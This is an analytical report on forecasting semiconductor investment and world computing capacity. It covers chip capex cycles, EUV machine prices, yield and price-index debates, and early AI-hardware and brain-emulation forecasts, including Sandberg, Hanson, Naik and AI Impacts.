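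These figures treat s as known. When the forecaster also has to estimate s from the same data, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the factor from 3.4 to 3.8. In Gartner's capex series from 2000 to 2015, s was about 0.35, higher than in the example, which gives a factor of 4.2 before that correction. Revenue was much steadier, with an s of about 0.17 and a ten-year factor of about 2.

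The choice of estimator depends on whether shocks to spending are permanent. The average of m successive logarithmic changes equals the last logarithm minus the first, divided by m, because the intermediate values cancel. This average is the end-year rate in continuous form. If shocks are permanent, the much-criticised end-year rate is the right estimator, and the intermediate years are useful only for estimating how volatile the series is. If spending instead returns to a trend line after each shock, the regression is better.

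The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts from the same capex data. For 2025, the random walk gives $65 billion, with a one-standard-deviation range of $16 billion to about $270 billion. The regression gives $82 billion, with a range of $55 billion to $123 billion. The regression forecast looks more precise mostly because of the assumption that the trend line exists and will continue.

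Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what followed. Basing each forecast on five yearly changes, they could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. On average the random walk was more accurate than the regression, especially over short periods. This is good evidence about technology costs but weaker evidence about chip spending, because they kept only the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Chip capex shows no significant trend on a comparable test. Its average yearly change in logarithms from 2000 to 2015 was 0.002, with a standard error of 0.09.

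### Rebounds narrow the range and lasting changes widen it

Chipmakers cut capex by 41% in 2009, then more than doubled it in 2010. Capex does not behave like a random walk when it rebounds in this way. In a random walk, the 2009 fall would permanently lower the starting point for later growth, and another bad shock would be as likely in 2010 as in any other year. If later changes tend to reverse earlier ones, shocks partly cancel, and the error grows more slowly than the formula implies.

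Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter θ, the share of each shock that carries into the next year's change. A negative θ means that part of the shock is reversed. In the example with s = 0.3, a θ of −0.5 would cut the ten-year factor from 3.4 to 2.0, while a θ of +0.5 would raise it to 4.9. Farmer and Lafond found mostly positive values for technology costs, so their standard correction would widen the range for capex, although the rebounds imply a narrower one.

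Gartner's figures suggest that the reversal in capex takes two years. Changes in successive years are almost uncorrelated, but changes two years apart have a correlation of about −0.45. This fits the pattern of earlier recoveries, in which the larger increase typically came in the second year. If half of each shock reverses after two years instead of one, the ten-year factor is about 2.2. The correlation is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.26, because there are only fifteen changes. But longer swings also suggest some reversal, since four-year changes in the logarithm of capex had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with the 0.70 that a random walk would produce.

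A lasting change in demand increases the uncertainty instead, because it alters the drift. If the future drift differs from the past one by an unknown amount with standard deviation d, the variance rises by d²T². For d = 0.10, or ten percentage points a year, this adds 1.0 to the variance over ten years. The factor of 2.0 from the rebound example then rises to 3.3, almost its value before allowing for rebounds.

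Chip investment has changed in this way several times. While capital intensity was falling, up to 2012, capex grew about four percentage points a year more slowly than revenue. The five-year average of capital intensity then rose from 18% to 27% by 2022, according to Jewell, so capex grew about four points a year faster than revenue. SEMI (2014) found that after 2009 chipmakers began to put more of their equipment money into upgrading existing fabs and less into new capacity. A growth rate estimated from years before and after 2009 therefore combines two different mixes of spending.

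It is hard to tell a temporary fall from a lasting one while it is happening. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), one speaker attributed the 2001 collapse largely to excess inventory rather than structural change. Revenue regained its 2000 level within four years, which supports that view, but capex took seven years to do so.

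### Causes and regularity of chip cycles

Whether rebounds will continue depends on what causes them. In the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm said that swings are amplified by the long wait for new capacity and by the low resale value of fabs, which discourages owners from leaving the industry. Chips also become obsolete quickly, so companies cannot smooth demand by storing them. Flamm added that new technology had driven several booms through bursts of demand, such as those from PCs in the early 1990s and the internet later in the decade. The economist Ariel Pakes pointed out that many chips go into durable goods, for which heavy sales now reduce demand later.

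Tan and Mathews (2007), in *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries*, tried to date the cycles more carefully than industry analysts had. They took quarterly chip sales from 1976 onward, removed inflation, seasonal effects and a slowly changing trend, and marked peaks and troughs at least three quarters apart. The peaks came in 1980, 1984, 1988, 1995, 2000 and 2004. The intervals between them averaged 4.8 years but ranged from 3.75 to 6.75 years. Using a separate method that searches for a regular wave, they found a main cycle of four years. The chip cycle therefore has a typical length, but it is too irregular for forecasters to predict when the next peak will come.

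They also estimated what drove the cycle, using a vector autoregression, a model in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Six quarters ahead, world economic output and chip production capacity each accounted for about 29% of the unpredictable variation in sales. Ten quarters ahead, the world economy accounted for about 90%. These shares deserve little confidence because the model had five variables and five lags, or 26 coefficients per equation, and only 40 quarters of data. It also measured technological progress by processor speed alone and left out capital spending because the figures were annual.

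Other research supports the broad result that sales and investment affect each other. *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles* found short-run feedback between chip sales and variables such as inventories and equipment orders, and long-run relationships that stayed stable over its sample. Competition can strengthen the feedback. According to Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, memory makers racing to expand before 2008 preferred not to cut back even as prices plunged.

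Analysts disagree about whether overinvestment starts the downturns. Jewell (2021), in *Semiconductor CapEx too strong?*, identified six years since 1984 in which capex grew more than 56%. Chip revenue fell the year after three of them, and its growth slowed by at least 21 percentage points the year after the other three. But revenue had grown exceptionally fast in those six years, so its growth would probably have slowed anyway. Jewell also cautioned that the pattern need not be causal.

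Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, found that excess spending correlated poorly with the severity of downturns. In his account, an unexpected change in demand starts each downturn, and the long delay between spending and output makes it hard for chipmakers to adjust. He counted 14 downturns since 1963, one every 4.4 years, and reported that world economic growth lost momentum before each one. That record would be more useful with a count of the times when the economy lost momentum and no chip downturn followed.

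The forecasting studies mostly looked months or a few years ahead. To predict turning points, *A Markov regime-switching model for the semiconductor industry cycles* (Liu and Chyi, 2006) modelled the industry as moving between distinct states. *Forecasting the semiconductor industry cycles by bootstrap prediction intervals* (Liu, 2007) used 11 variables and 92 months of data to forecast 24 months ahead. *Semiconductor industry cycles*, a later comparison of methods, found that Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions, beat unrestricted vector autoregressions of the kind Tan and Mathews used. Such models may help a chipmaker decide when to order equipment, but they are little help in estimating a growth rate for the next decade.

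### Did the cycle weaken after 2013?

The standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of Gartner's capex series was 0.41 from 2001 to 2011 and 0.10 from 2012 to 2015. A forecaster who used 0.10 instead of 0.35 in the random-walk formula would have reduced the ten-year factor from 4.2 to 1.5, but four yearly changes are very little evidence for claiming so much more precision.

The 41% jump in 2017 weakens the case that the industry was maturing, especially since capex had risen only 4% the year before, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex History and Forecast 1983-2020*. Capex rose 36% in 2021, according to Design & Reuse's *Semi Industry Capex Forecast to Jump 24% and Reach Over $190 Billion* (2022), which forecast that 2020–2022 would be the first three consecutive years of double-digit increases since 1993–1995. The 15% rise that Jewell later reported for 2022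 completed the run. These increases were smaller than the 118% rise in 2010, but unlike that rise, they did not follow a collapse.

Revenue still fell in some years. Jewell put the decline at 12% in 2019, compared with 9% in 2009, and the Semiconductor Industry Association reported a fall of 8.2% in 2023. Hutcheson described the industry as calmer since 2010 but warned against assuming that its structure had changed. The evidence supports his caution, because although capex did not collapse again as it had in 2001–02 and 2008–09, neither capex nor revenue grew steadily.

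More recently, some analysts have argued that the old cycle has ended for a different reason. In Evertiq's *AI, embargoes, and the end of the chip cycle* (2025), the analyst Claus Aasholm argues that subsidies, trade restrictions and AI now drive investment decisions. In *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle* (December 2025), he noted that revenue should peak that quarter if it followed the usual 16-quarter cycle. Revenue kept rising instead, and by spring 2026 monthly chip sales were 88% higher than a year earlier (YCharts, *Worldwide Semiconductor Billings*). Measured against the volatility of yearly revenue from 2000 to 2014, a rise of that size is about three and a half standard deviations above the average.

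## From dollars to factories, chips and computation

A growth rate for capital spending describes money, but forecasters want to know about computation. To get from one to the other, they have to convert dollars into machines, machines into wafers, wafers into working chips, and chips into calculations per second:

capacity added each year = equipment spending × machines per dollar × wafers per machine × good chips per wafer × FLOP/s per chip

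| Step | Conversion rate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars to equipment | Machines per dollar | Prices rise with each generation, and suppliers can run out of capacity |
| Equipment to wafer capacity | Wafers per machine per year | Upgrades raise output, but advanced chips need more passes through the machines |
| Wafers to working chips | Good chips per wafer | Chip size and yield |
| Chips to computation | FLOP/s per chip | Design and purpose of the chip |

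To project growth, a forecaster needs to know only how fast each rate changes. Estimating capacity at a given date is harder because it requires the rates themselves, and companies publish few of them.

### The price of a machine

The most expensive machines in an advanced fab are extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer. Asia Business Daily's *'Super Eul' ASML Sold 42 EUV Machines Last Year* (2022) reports that it sold 42 in 2021 for €6.3 billion, or €150 million each. ASML's *Financial performance* lists recorded sales of 48 in 2025, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, or about €242 million each. Spending on EUV systems rose 84% in four years, while the number of machines sold rose 14%.

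The newer machines also do more work. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML said that most of the standard EUV systems it sold in 2025 could process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, and that it had raised the price to match. If the 2021 machines all ran at 160 and the 2025 machines at 220, the price per unit of hourly output rose about 17% over the four years, compared with 61% for the price per machine. Part of that 17% is due to four of the 48 systems, which were of a new and much more expensive type. Capacity therefore grew more than a forecaster would estimate from the number of machines, but less than they would estimate from spending in euros.

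Hourly output also counts passes through the machine rather than finished wafers. A wafer goes through lithography once for each patterned layer, and ASML's *2021 Annual Report* notes that chipmakers were using EUV for more layers of their advanced logic chips. A machine that makes 200 passes an hour can complete 20 wafers an hour if each needs 10 EUV layers, but only 10 if each needs 20.

Chipmakers cannot buy this equipment in smaller pieces. An EUV system makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into a plasma that emits the light. A laser with half the power would not give half the light, because the plasma does not form below a certain intensity. A chipmaker with €75 million to spend in 2021 could not buy half of the average system, but it could use an older kind of lithography or pay a foundry that already owned EUV machines. The same is true of a whole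 fab, because a production line needs every type of tool before it can finish a single wafer.

This lumpiness matters less for the whole industry, which buys more than 40 machines a year, than for a single company. It would matter more if budgets stopped growing while machine prices kept rising. If spending stayed at €6.3 billion a year and the price per machine doubled every five years, annual sales would fall from 42 machines to about ten in a decade.

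More money does not always buy more machines, either. In 2021, demand exceeded what ASML could produce, so extra orders only lengthened the queue. Chipmakers instead bought upgrades for machines they already owned. ASML described these upgrades as the most effective way to raise wafer output because customers could install them quickly. Chipmakers can buy upgrades in much smaller increments than new fabs, which partly offsets the fact that they cannot buy part of a machine.

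### Why some analysts expected fabs to need less capital

Chipmaking can become less capital-intensive even as machines get more expensive. One of Iltgen's main reasons for forecasting lower capital intensity was the move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. Equipment for the larger wafers cost 30–40% more but offered about twice the capacity, which cut equipment cost per unit of capacity by 30–35%. He also expected most companies to move to new manufacturing processes less often, and to rely more on clever chip design and less on the latest equipment.

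One likely reason capital intensity rose again after 2012 is that wafers did not get larger again, so the savings from larger wafers could not continue. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that in 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre process. That process arrived in 2012 on 300-millimetre wafers, and 450-millimetre wafers had not appeared by 2020.

Iltgen's outlook depended on much slower growth in equipment costs. He estimated that the equipment cost of each wafer start (a wafer entering production) had risen 17% a year. He calculated that this growth would have to slow to about 5% a year for chip production costs to keep falling by 20–25% a year.

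### From wafers to working chips and FLOP/s

The number of chips on a wafer depends on their size, and so does the share that work. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and a single defect ruins a chip. The yield is then

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, chips of one square centimetre have a yield of 90%, and the wafer gives about 640 good ones. Chips of eight square centimetres have a yield of 45%, and the wafer gives about 40, before counting the partial chips lost at its edge. If the manufacturer halves the defect rate, output of the larger chip rises by almost half without any new machines.

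A defect does not always ruin a chip. Chipmakers can add spare circuits, which save some chips but make every chip larger. They can also switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a cheaper model, and they sort working chips by speed, as Flamm describes. A count of "good chips" therefore covers products with quite different amounts of computing power.

Converting chips into FLOP/s is the least stable step. A wafer of memory chips adds no FLOP/s, although computers need the memory. Even for processors, speed does not keep pace with the number of transistors. Flamm found that Intel desktop processors' performance on standard tests of ordinary and mathematical computing grew by roughly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and only 17–25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

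Growth in processor speed slowed after 2004 because of heat. Until then, smaller transistors had let chips run at ever higher clock rates (the number of basic steps per second). When the heat became too costly to remove, Intel used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Software benefits from the additional processors only if it can divide its work among them. A forecaster who assumed in 2004 that speed would keep following its late-1990s trend would have been wrong even with a perfect forecast of spending, wafers and yield.

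### Flamm's decomposition

Most of these conversions also appear in a formula for the price of a single device, such as a transistor or a bit of memory. In Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, the price is

price per device = markup × processing cost per area × chip area ÷ devices per chip

The markup is the ratio of price to manufacturing cost. Processing cost per area is what the manufacturer spends to produce a given area of good silicon, so it covers both the cost of equipment and the yield. For continuous growth rates, the formula becomes a sum:

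growth in price per device = growth in markup + growth in processing cost per area + growth in chip area − growth in devices per chip

Moore's law describes only the last term. If the other terms worsen, the cost per device can rise even while the number of devices on each chip keeps doubling.

In the basic example, a new process arrives every three years and halves the area of each device. Chips hold four times as many devices and double in area, while markup and processing cost stay constant. The price per device therefore halves in three years, a fall of 23% a year compounded continuously or 21% compounded annually. If a new process arrives every two years with the same effects, the price falls 29% a year, compounded annually. If better design also limits the growth in chip area to a factor of 1.4, the price falls 41% a year.

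Flamm used these scenarios to test the popular explanation that prices fell steeply in the late 1990s because new processes had begun to arrive every two years instead of three. The data on DRAM, the main working memory of computers, did not fit, because the number of bits per area of silicon grew 42% a year from 1976 to 1994 but only 37% a year from 1996 to 1999. He concluded that the faster fall in DRAM prices must have had other causes, although he doubted whether the data included the most advanced manufacturers.

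The formula also shows how rising equipment costs affect the conversion. According to Intel's 2015 figures, reproduced by Flamm, processing a given area of wafer cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002, a rise of about 8% a year. Transistor area shrank by 96% over the same period, so the cost per transistor still fell by 89%. More expensive fabs therefore slowed the fall in transistor costs but didn't stop it, as long as transistors shrank fast enough.

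Outside Intel, that condition may have failed from about 2012. Chip designers without fabs, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly than in the past or had stopped falling. Both skipped the 20/22-nanometre generation for graphics chips and waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move to a new process. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said transistors made with its 14-nanometre process cost more than before.

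Flamm suggests that production volume could explain much of the difference. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, the templates for printing its circuits. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001, while a set for a 14-nanometre chip cost an estimated $10 million to $18 million. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer. Over 500 wafers, they add $20,000 to $36,000, several times the cost of processing the wafer. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, so masks added little to the cost of each one.

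Intel's figures are also less reliable than they appear. In a 2012 presentation, Intel reported that its cost per transistor fell by 89% between its 90-nanometre process, introduced in 2004, and its 22-nanometre process. In 2015 it reported a fall of 74% over the same steps. As a share of the 90-nanometre cost, the 22-nanometre cost was therefore about 2.3 times as high in the later version. Flamm thinks Intel had probably stopped calculating transistor density from real chips and begun using a theoretical measure.

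### Three corrections for one spending series

The choice of price correction can matter more than the choice of growth rate. According to Gartner, chipmakers' capital spending rose from $44.4 billion in 2001 to $48.7 billion in 2004, or 3.1% a year in nominal terms. The table shows how different corrections change that rate.

| Price used for the correction | Yearly price change | Real growth in capex per year |
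|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.1% |
| General inflation | about +2% | 1% |
| Equipment cost per wafer start | +17% | −12% |
| Quality-adjusted chip prices | −28.2% | +44% |

Over the three years, real spending falls by about a third with the equipment correction and nearly triples with the chip-price correction.

Adjusting spending for general US inflation expresses it in terms of everything else the money could have bought. This is the right correction for a forecaster who will later add growth in price-performance.

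The equipment figure is Iltgen's long-run average, used here as a rough substitute for an equipment price index. It is probably too high for these years, when chipmakers were adopting 300-millimetre wafers. If it were 5% a year, real spending would fall by 2% a year instead of 12%. Dividing spending by equipment cost per wafer start gives an estimate of how many wafers the new equipment can process. An equipment price index would also adjust for machines' ability to print finer patterns, so it would rise more slowly and give higher real growth.

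The chip-price correction comes from *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006). Applying it to capital spending gives the quantity of constant-quality chips the money could have bought. But chipmakers spent the money on fabs, so the 44% does not measure real growth in production capacity.

This index is better suited to chip revenue, which grew from $139 billion to $213 billion over the same years, or 15% a year. Adjusted for chip prices using the index, revenue grew about 61% a year, counting improvements in the chips as growth. That rate is probably too high for the world as a whole. The index covers American producers, who specialised in microprocessors (the chips that run a computer's programs), and microprocessor prices fell unusually fast. Flamm put microprocessors at more than 37% of American integrated circuit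 production in 2002, compared with 20% worldwide.

Economic quality also differs from computing speed. Flamm divided the average price of a microprocessor by its quality-adjusted price index to measure the quality of the average chip. This measure rose 176% a year from 1995 to 1999, but he later estimated that processor performance grew about 60% a year. Revenue corrected with such an index can therefore grow much faster than the number of calculations the chips can perform.

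### How fast chip prices fell

Aizcorbe and colleagues found that chip prices fell about twice as fast in the late 1990s as before, and that the decline then slowed most of the way back to its earlier rate.

| Yearly price change | 1975–1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All integrated circuits | −22.5% | −47.1% | −28.2% |
| Microprocessors | −30.0% (from 1988) | −63.1% | −40.5% |
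| DRAM | −28.4% | −48.3% | −11.1% |

Statistical tests supported changes in the microprocessor trend in 1994 and 2001. For the index of all integrated circuits, the tests supported only one change, in 1995, and the evidence for it was weaker. The slowdown in that broader index after 2001 could therefore be ordinary variation.

Even a real change in the price trend need not mean a change in technology. Aizcorbe and colleagues split price changes into changes in markup and cost, using Intel's accounts for microprocessors and Micron's for DRAM. Micron's markup fell by 15% a year from 1995 to 2001 and then rose by 11% a year to 2004. These changes account for much of the swing in DRAM prices. Intel's production cost per transistor on its most advanced chips fell by a steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. They concluded that technical progress had sped up in the 1990s but had not slowed around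 2001. A forecaster who extended the 1994–2001 price trend would have mistaken a temporary fall in markups for technical progress.

Flamm followed prices further and found a much larger slowdown in their decline. His index for Intel desktop processors fell 50% a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004 but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, with an uneven path in between. Korean export prices for DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose about 2% a year over the next five years. Quality-adjusted prices of foundry wafers fell 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010.

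In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that the prices of Intel's processors fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official US index showed a fall of only 6% a year. Over four years, the first rate leaves prices at 11% of their starting level and the second at 78%. For the same revenue, the first rate therefore implies about seven times as many chips as the second.

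Their criticism of the official index starts with Intel's price lists. A matched-model index, the kind they believe the official statisticians used, follows the price of the same chip from one month to the next. Until the early 2000s, Intel cut the price of older chips as better ones appeared, so the index fell. All the models introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 20% of those introduced after 2009. If old chips keep their list prices while new ones offer more speed for the same money, a matched-model index shows almost no change.

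Byrne and colleagues therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on quality and then measures how price changes when quality is held constant. They measured quality by speed on standard test programs. They used only prices from a chip's first year on sale, because Intel might have been giving unpublished discounts on older models.

Flamm used a hedonic index too, but with many technical features, including clock rate, memory size and power use. He argues that controlling for speed alone is not enough, because features that raise production costs affect the price even if they add no speed. In a simulation with a true price fall of $10, a regression on speed alone gave a fall of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So (2017), who closely reproduced the rapid price declines and then found much slower ones after adding technical features. They also noted that Intel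 sold most of its processors after their first year, so first-year prices give too much weight to early, small sales.

Byrne and colleagues object that an index based on technical features, such as clock rates, may not capture real progress. Clock rates stopped rising after 2004, but Intel kept making its processors faster in other ways.

Flamm tested for hidden discounts by comparing Intel's list prices with shop prices for 163 processors. He found no change in the relationship between the two after 2006. This is evidence against a sudden shift that year, but the shop data end in 2010, before most of the period when the two indexes differ most. Neither side had the prices that large computer makers paid.

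For forecasts of computing capacity, speed per dollar matters more than the price of a fixed set of features. A rough calculation suggests that speed per dollar improved fairly rapidly. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of new Intel desktop chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of a unit of performance fell about 31% a year. That is slower than their own figure of 42%, but much faster than the 3.5% in Flamm's index. The calculation ignores how many of each chip Intel sold. Flamm's evidence is more relevant to whether transistors were still getting cheaper to make.

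### Capacity responds slowly to investment

Fabs last for many years, so one year's investment adds only a small part of total capacity. The standard formula for a stock of capital is

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + I(t)

where K is the stock at the start of a year, I is investment during the year, and d is the share of the stock that owners retire each year. Both K and I must be in real terms. To track wafer capacity, for instance, a forecaster would divide each year's spending by the cost of a unit of capacity in that year.

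Suppose the stock is 100 and owners retire 10% of it a year. Investment of 10 a year keeps it constant. If investment doubles to 20 and stays there, the stock eventually doubles too, but takes almost seven years to get halfway. New fabs also take time to build. If the delay is L years, I(t − L) replaces I(t). The table shows the effect of a three-year delay.

| Years after investment doubles | Stock with no delay | Stock with a three-year delay |
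|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 127 | 100 |
| 5 | 141 | 119 |
| 10 | 165 | 152 |

A fab takes two to five years to go from the decision to build to full output, so three years is within the range. A new chip design then has its own start-up period. Flamm reports that Intel's economic expert in a European antitrust case said production of a new processor usually stayed low for three to five quarters.

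The same arithmetic shows how chip capacity could stay fairly steady during the spending swings of 2009 and 2010. Capital spending averaged about $45 billion a year from 2000 to 2009, which would maintain a stock of $450 billion at a 10% retirement rate. From that starting point, ignoring price changes and building delays, the 41% cut in spending in 2009 would shrink the stock by 4%, and the 118% rise in 2010 would then increase it by 3%. A forecast that treated either year's spending growth as capacity growth would therefore be far off.

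The retirement rate is uncertain. ASML reported in 2021 that nearly 94% of the lithography systems it had ever sold were still in use. For one model line, introduced thirty years earlier, the share was 90%. If the average machine in that line was fifteen years old, owners had retired about 0.7% of the machines a year.

Old machines still process wafers but cannot make the most advanced chips, so capacity can stop being leading-edge long before the machines are retired. Flamm found no recent studies of how quickly fabs lose economic value, but he did find signs that they were lasting longer, including renewed growth in capacity for 200-millimetre wafers, which suit chips sold in small numbers. If 2% of the stock were retired each year instead of 10%, and investment doubled from a level that had just matched retirements, the stock would take about 34 years to get halfway to its new level.

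## Early forecasts and spending as a check on world computing capacity

Forecasts of AI hardware from 2008 to 2016 mostly extrapolated the price of computation and combined it with a budget, without modeling how capital spending leads to fabs and chips. Researchers used total spending only later, to check whether the world could have paid for the computing capacity that others had estimated.

### Price trends and project budgets

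Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running a detailed software model of it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated when a project could afford a computer fast enough to run such a model in real time, assuming that Moore's law would continue unchanged. By their trend estimates, processing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers, equivalent to annual growth of 86% and 43%.

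The forecast uses two budgets, $1 million for a project and $1 billion for a "Manhattan project". The larger budget buys a thousand times as much computation, which brings the forecast date forward by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the commodity trend.

| Detail of the brain model | FLOP/s needed | $1 million, commodity | $1 million, supercomputer | $1 billion, commodity | $1 billion, supercomputer |
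|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |

The budgets do not change from year to year. If the $1 million budget had grown by 10% a year from 2008, the 2042 date would have moved forward to about 2035, while the 2019 date would have come less than two years earlier. Budget growth therefore changes the dates most when hardware improves slowly.

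This calculation depends indirectly on chip-industry investment but includes no figure for it. Computation got cheaper partly because companies kept building fabs for new manufacturing processes. A forecaster who extends the price trend assumes that companies will keep investing enough to sustain it, without estimating the amount required.

Hard drives show how such a trend can break. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, found that the cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several drive factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

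### Sandberg's model and Hanson's objection

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario has its own computing requirement C, budget B and future path of computing power per dollar, M(t). The hardware is good enough from the first year in which

M(t) × B ≥ C

In Sandberg's model, brain emulation arrives once computing, scanning technology and neuroscience are all ready. He drew the project's budget from a range of $1 million to $1 billion, giving each tenfold step the same probability. The range is the same for 2030 as for 2090, and the model does not include industry investment. He suggested that data on research funding could improve the budget part of the model.

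To model hardware prices, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve to random resamples of historical data. The curve rises quickly and then levels off, so the cost of computation eventually reaches a floor. With the data in version 1.2 of the paper, the median arrival date was 2064 among scenarios in which emulation arrives, and hardware never became good enough in 20% of all scenarios. With the older data from earlier versions, the median was 2059, and hardware never became good enough in 51% of scenarios.

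On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version in which costs approached their floor by about 2040. He accepted that progress could slow, but found it "crazy implausible" that artificial computing would permanently stop getting cheaper while still costing far more than a biological brain. He added that a project budget that never grows seems to imply an end to economic growth.

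Hanson's point about budgets affects whether emulation ever becomes affordable more than it affects the predicted dates. At 3% growth a year, a budget rises about fourfold in 50 years, which is small compared with the thousandfold range Sandberg already used. But it would rise a thousandfold in about 234 years, so emulation could eventually become affordable in many scenarios that the model counts as permanent failures.

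Removing the floor does not bring emulation closer either. When Sandberg used a pure exponential curve, which has no floor, the median date moved later, to 2115. The exponential followed the long-run price trend, while the S-shaped curve reflected faster progress after 2000. Hanson was right that the floor was hard to defend, but the assumed speed of improvement affected the median date more than the floor did.

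### Hilbert and López's inventory

A forecaster estimating the capacity of all the world's computers also needs to know how many there are. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López inventoried 60 technologies for storing, communicating and computing information, covering 1986 to 2007. The table gives their totals for computing, in instructions per second, as quoted in *Global computing capacity*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The growth rates are calculated from these totals.

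| Year | Instructions per second | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Most of this capacity was of little use for running arbitrary programs. General-purpose computers made up 40% of the total in 1986 but 3% in 2007, according to the summary in Naik (2014), a set of research notes. The other 97% in 2007 was in application-specific chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs). Two-thirds of the general-purpose capacity that year was in personal computers and a quarter was in game consoles.

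Spending growth explains very little of the increase in computing capacity after 2000. Between 2000 and 2007, chip revenue rose by about 25% and capex hardly rose at all, while Hilbert and López's total for computing capacity rose 109-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom's middle estimate is that price-performance improves tenfold every 5.6 years, which gives an 18-fold improvement over those seven years. Multiplying that by the growth in revenue gives an increase of about 22-fold.

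This is close to the growth of general-purpose computing, which would have expanded about 25-fold at its long-run average of 58% a year. The total grew much faster because of application-specific chips. Their contribution may reflect a real shift towards cheaper kinds of computation, or the difficulty of counting very different chips in the same unit.

### Naik's estimate for 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, hired Vipul Naik to update such data. One question behind the project, according to MIRI's *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)*, is how quickly a government or large company could expand its computing capacity in a push for advanced AI.

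In February 2014, Naik estimated that all the world's computers running at full capacity could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. He called this a "guesstimate" and did not show how he reached it. He also thought that running them all at full capacity would use a prohibitive amount of energy.

Only the lower end of AI Impacts' range follows from Hilbert and López's data, though AI Impacts describes the whole range as based on them. If the 2007 total had kept growing at 83% a year, Hilbert and López's rate for application-specific computing as reported in Naik's notes, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²² by 2014. Reaching 10²⁴ by then would have required growth of about 240% a year, far above any rate in the inventory. Even the lower figure assumes that one instruction is roughly equivalent to one floating-point operation, a conversion that Naik left open.

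### Could the world have paid for it?

AI Impacts (2016) rejected Naik's range because of the hardware's cost. The cheapest hardware it knew of was GPUs at about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If hardware lasts three years, keeping one GFLOP/s in service costs about $1 a year. Naik's lower figure of 10¹³ GFLOP/s would therefore cost about $10 trillion a year, or about 13% of gross world product, which was then around $80 trillion. His upper figure would cost about 13 times gross world product.

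In *Mysteries of global hardware*, Grace (2016) reached the same conclusion by comparing the hardware's value with the world's wealth. She first tripled Naik's range to allow for two more years of growth. At $3 per GFLOP/s, the hardware would have been worth 40% to 4,000% of that wealth. Grace also considered whether large projects might pay much less for computation, but the supercomputer Titan did not seem cheaper per calculation than its GPUs.

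AI Impacts then used spending to make its own estimate for the end of 2015.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware in 2015 | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity bought, at $3 per GFLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Stock, if hardware lasts three years | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| After allowing for other errors | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| After comparison with the 2007 inventory | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

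The allowance for other errors reflects that buyers probably bought less hardware in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015, and that much of what they bought was not the cheapest available. Both would make the stock smaller, while longer hardware lifetimes and falling prices would make it larger. AI Impacts judged that the net effect lowered the estimate by less than a factor of four. Finally, it raised the low figure to match Hilbert and López's total for 2007, since capacity was unlikely to have shrunk after that year.

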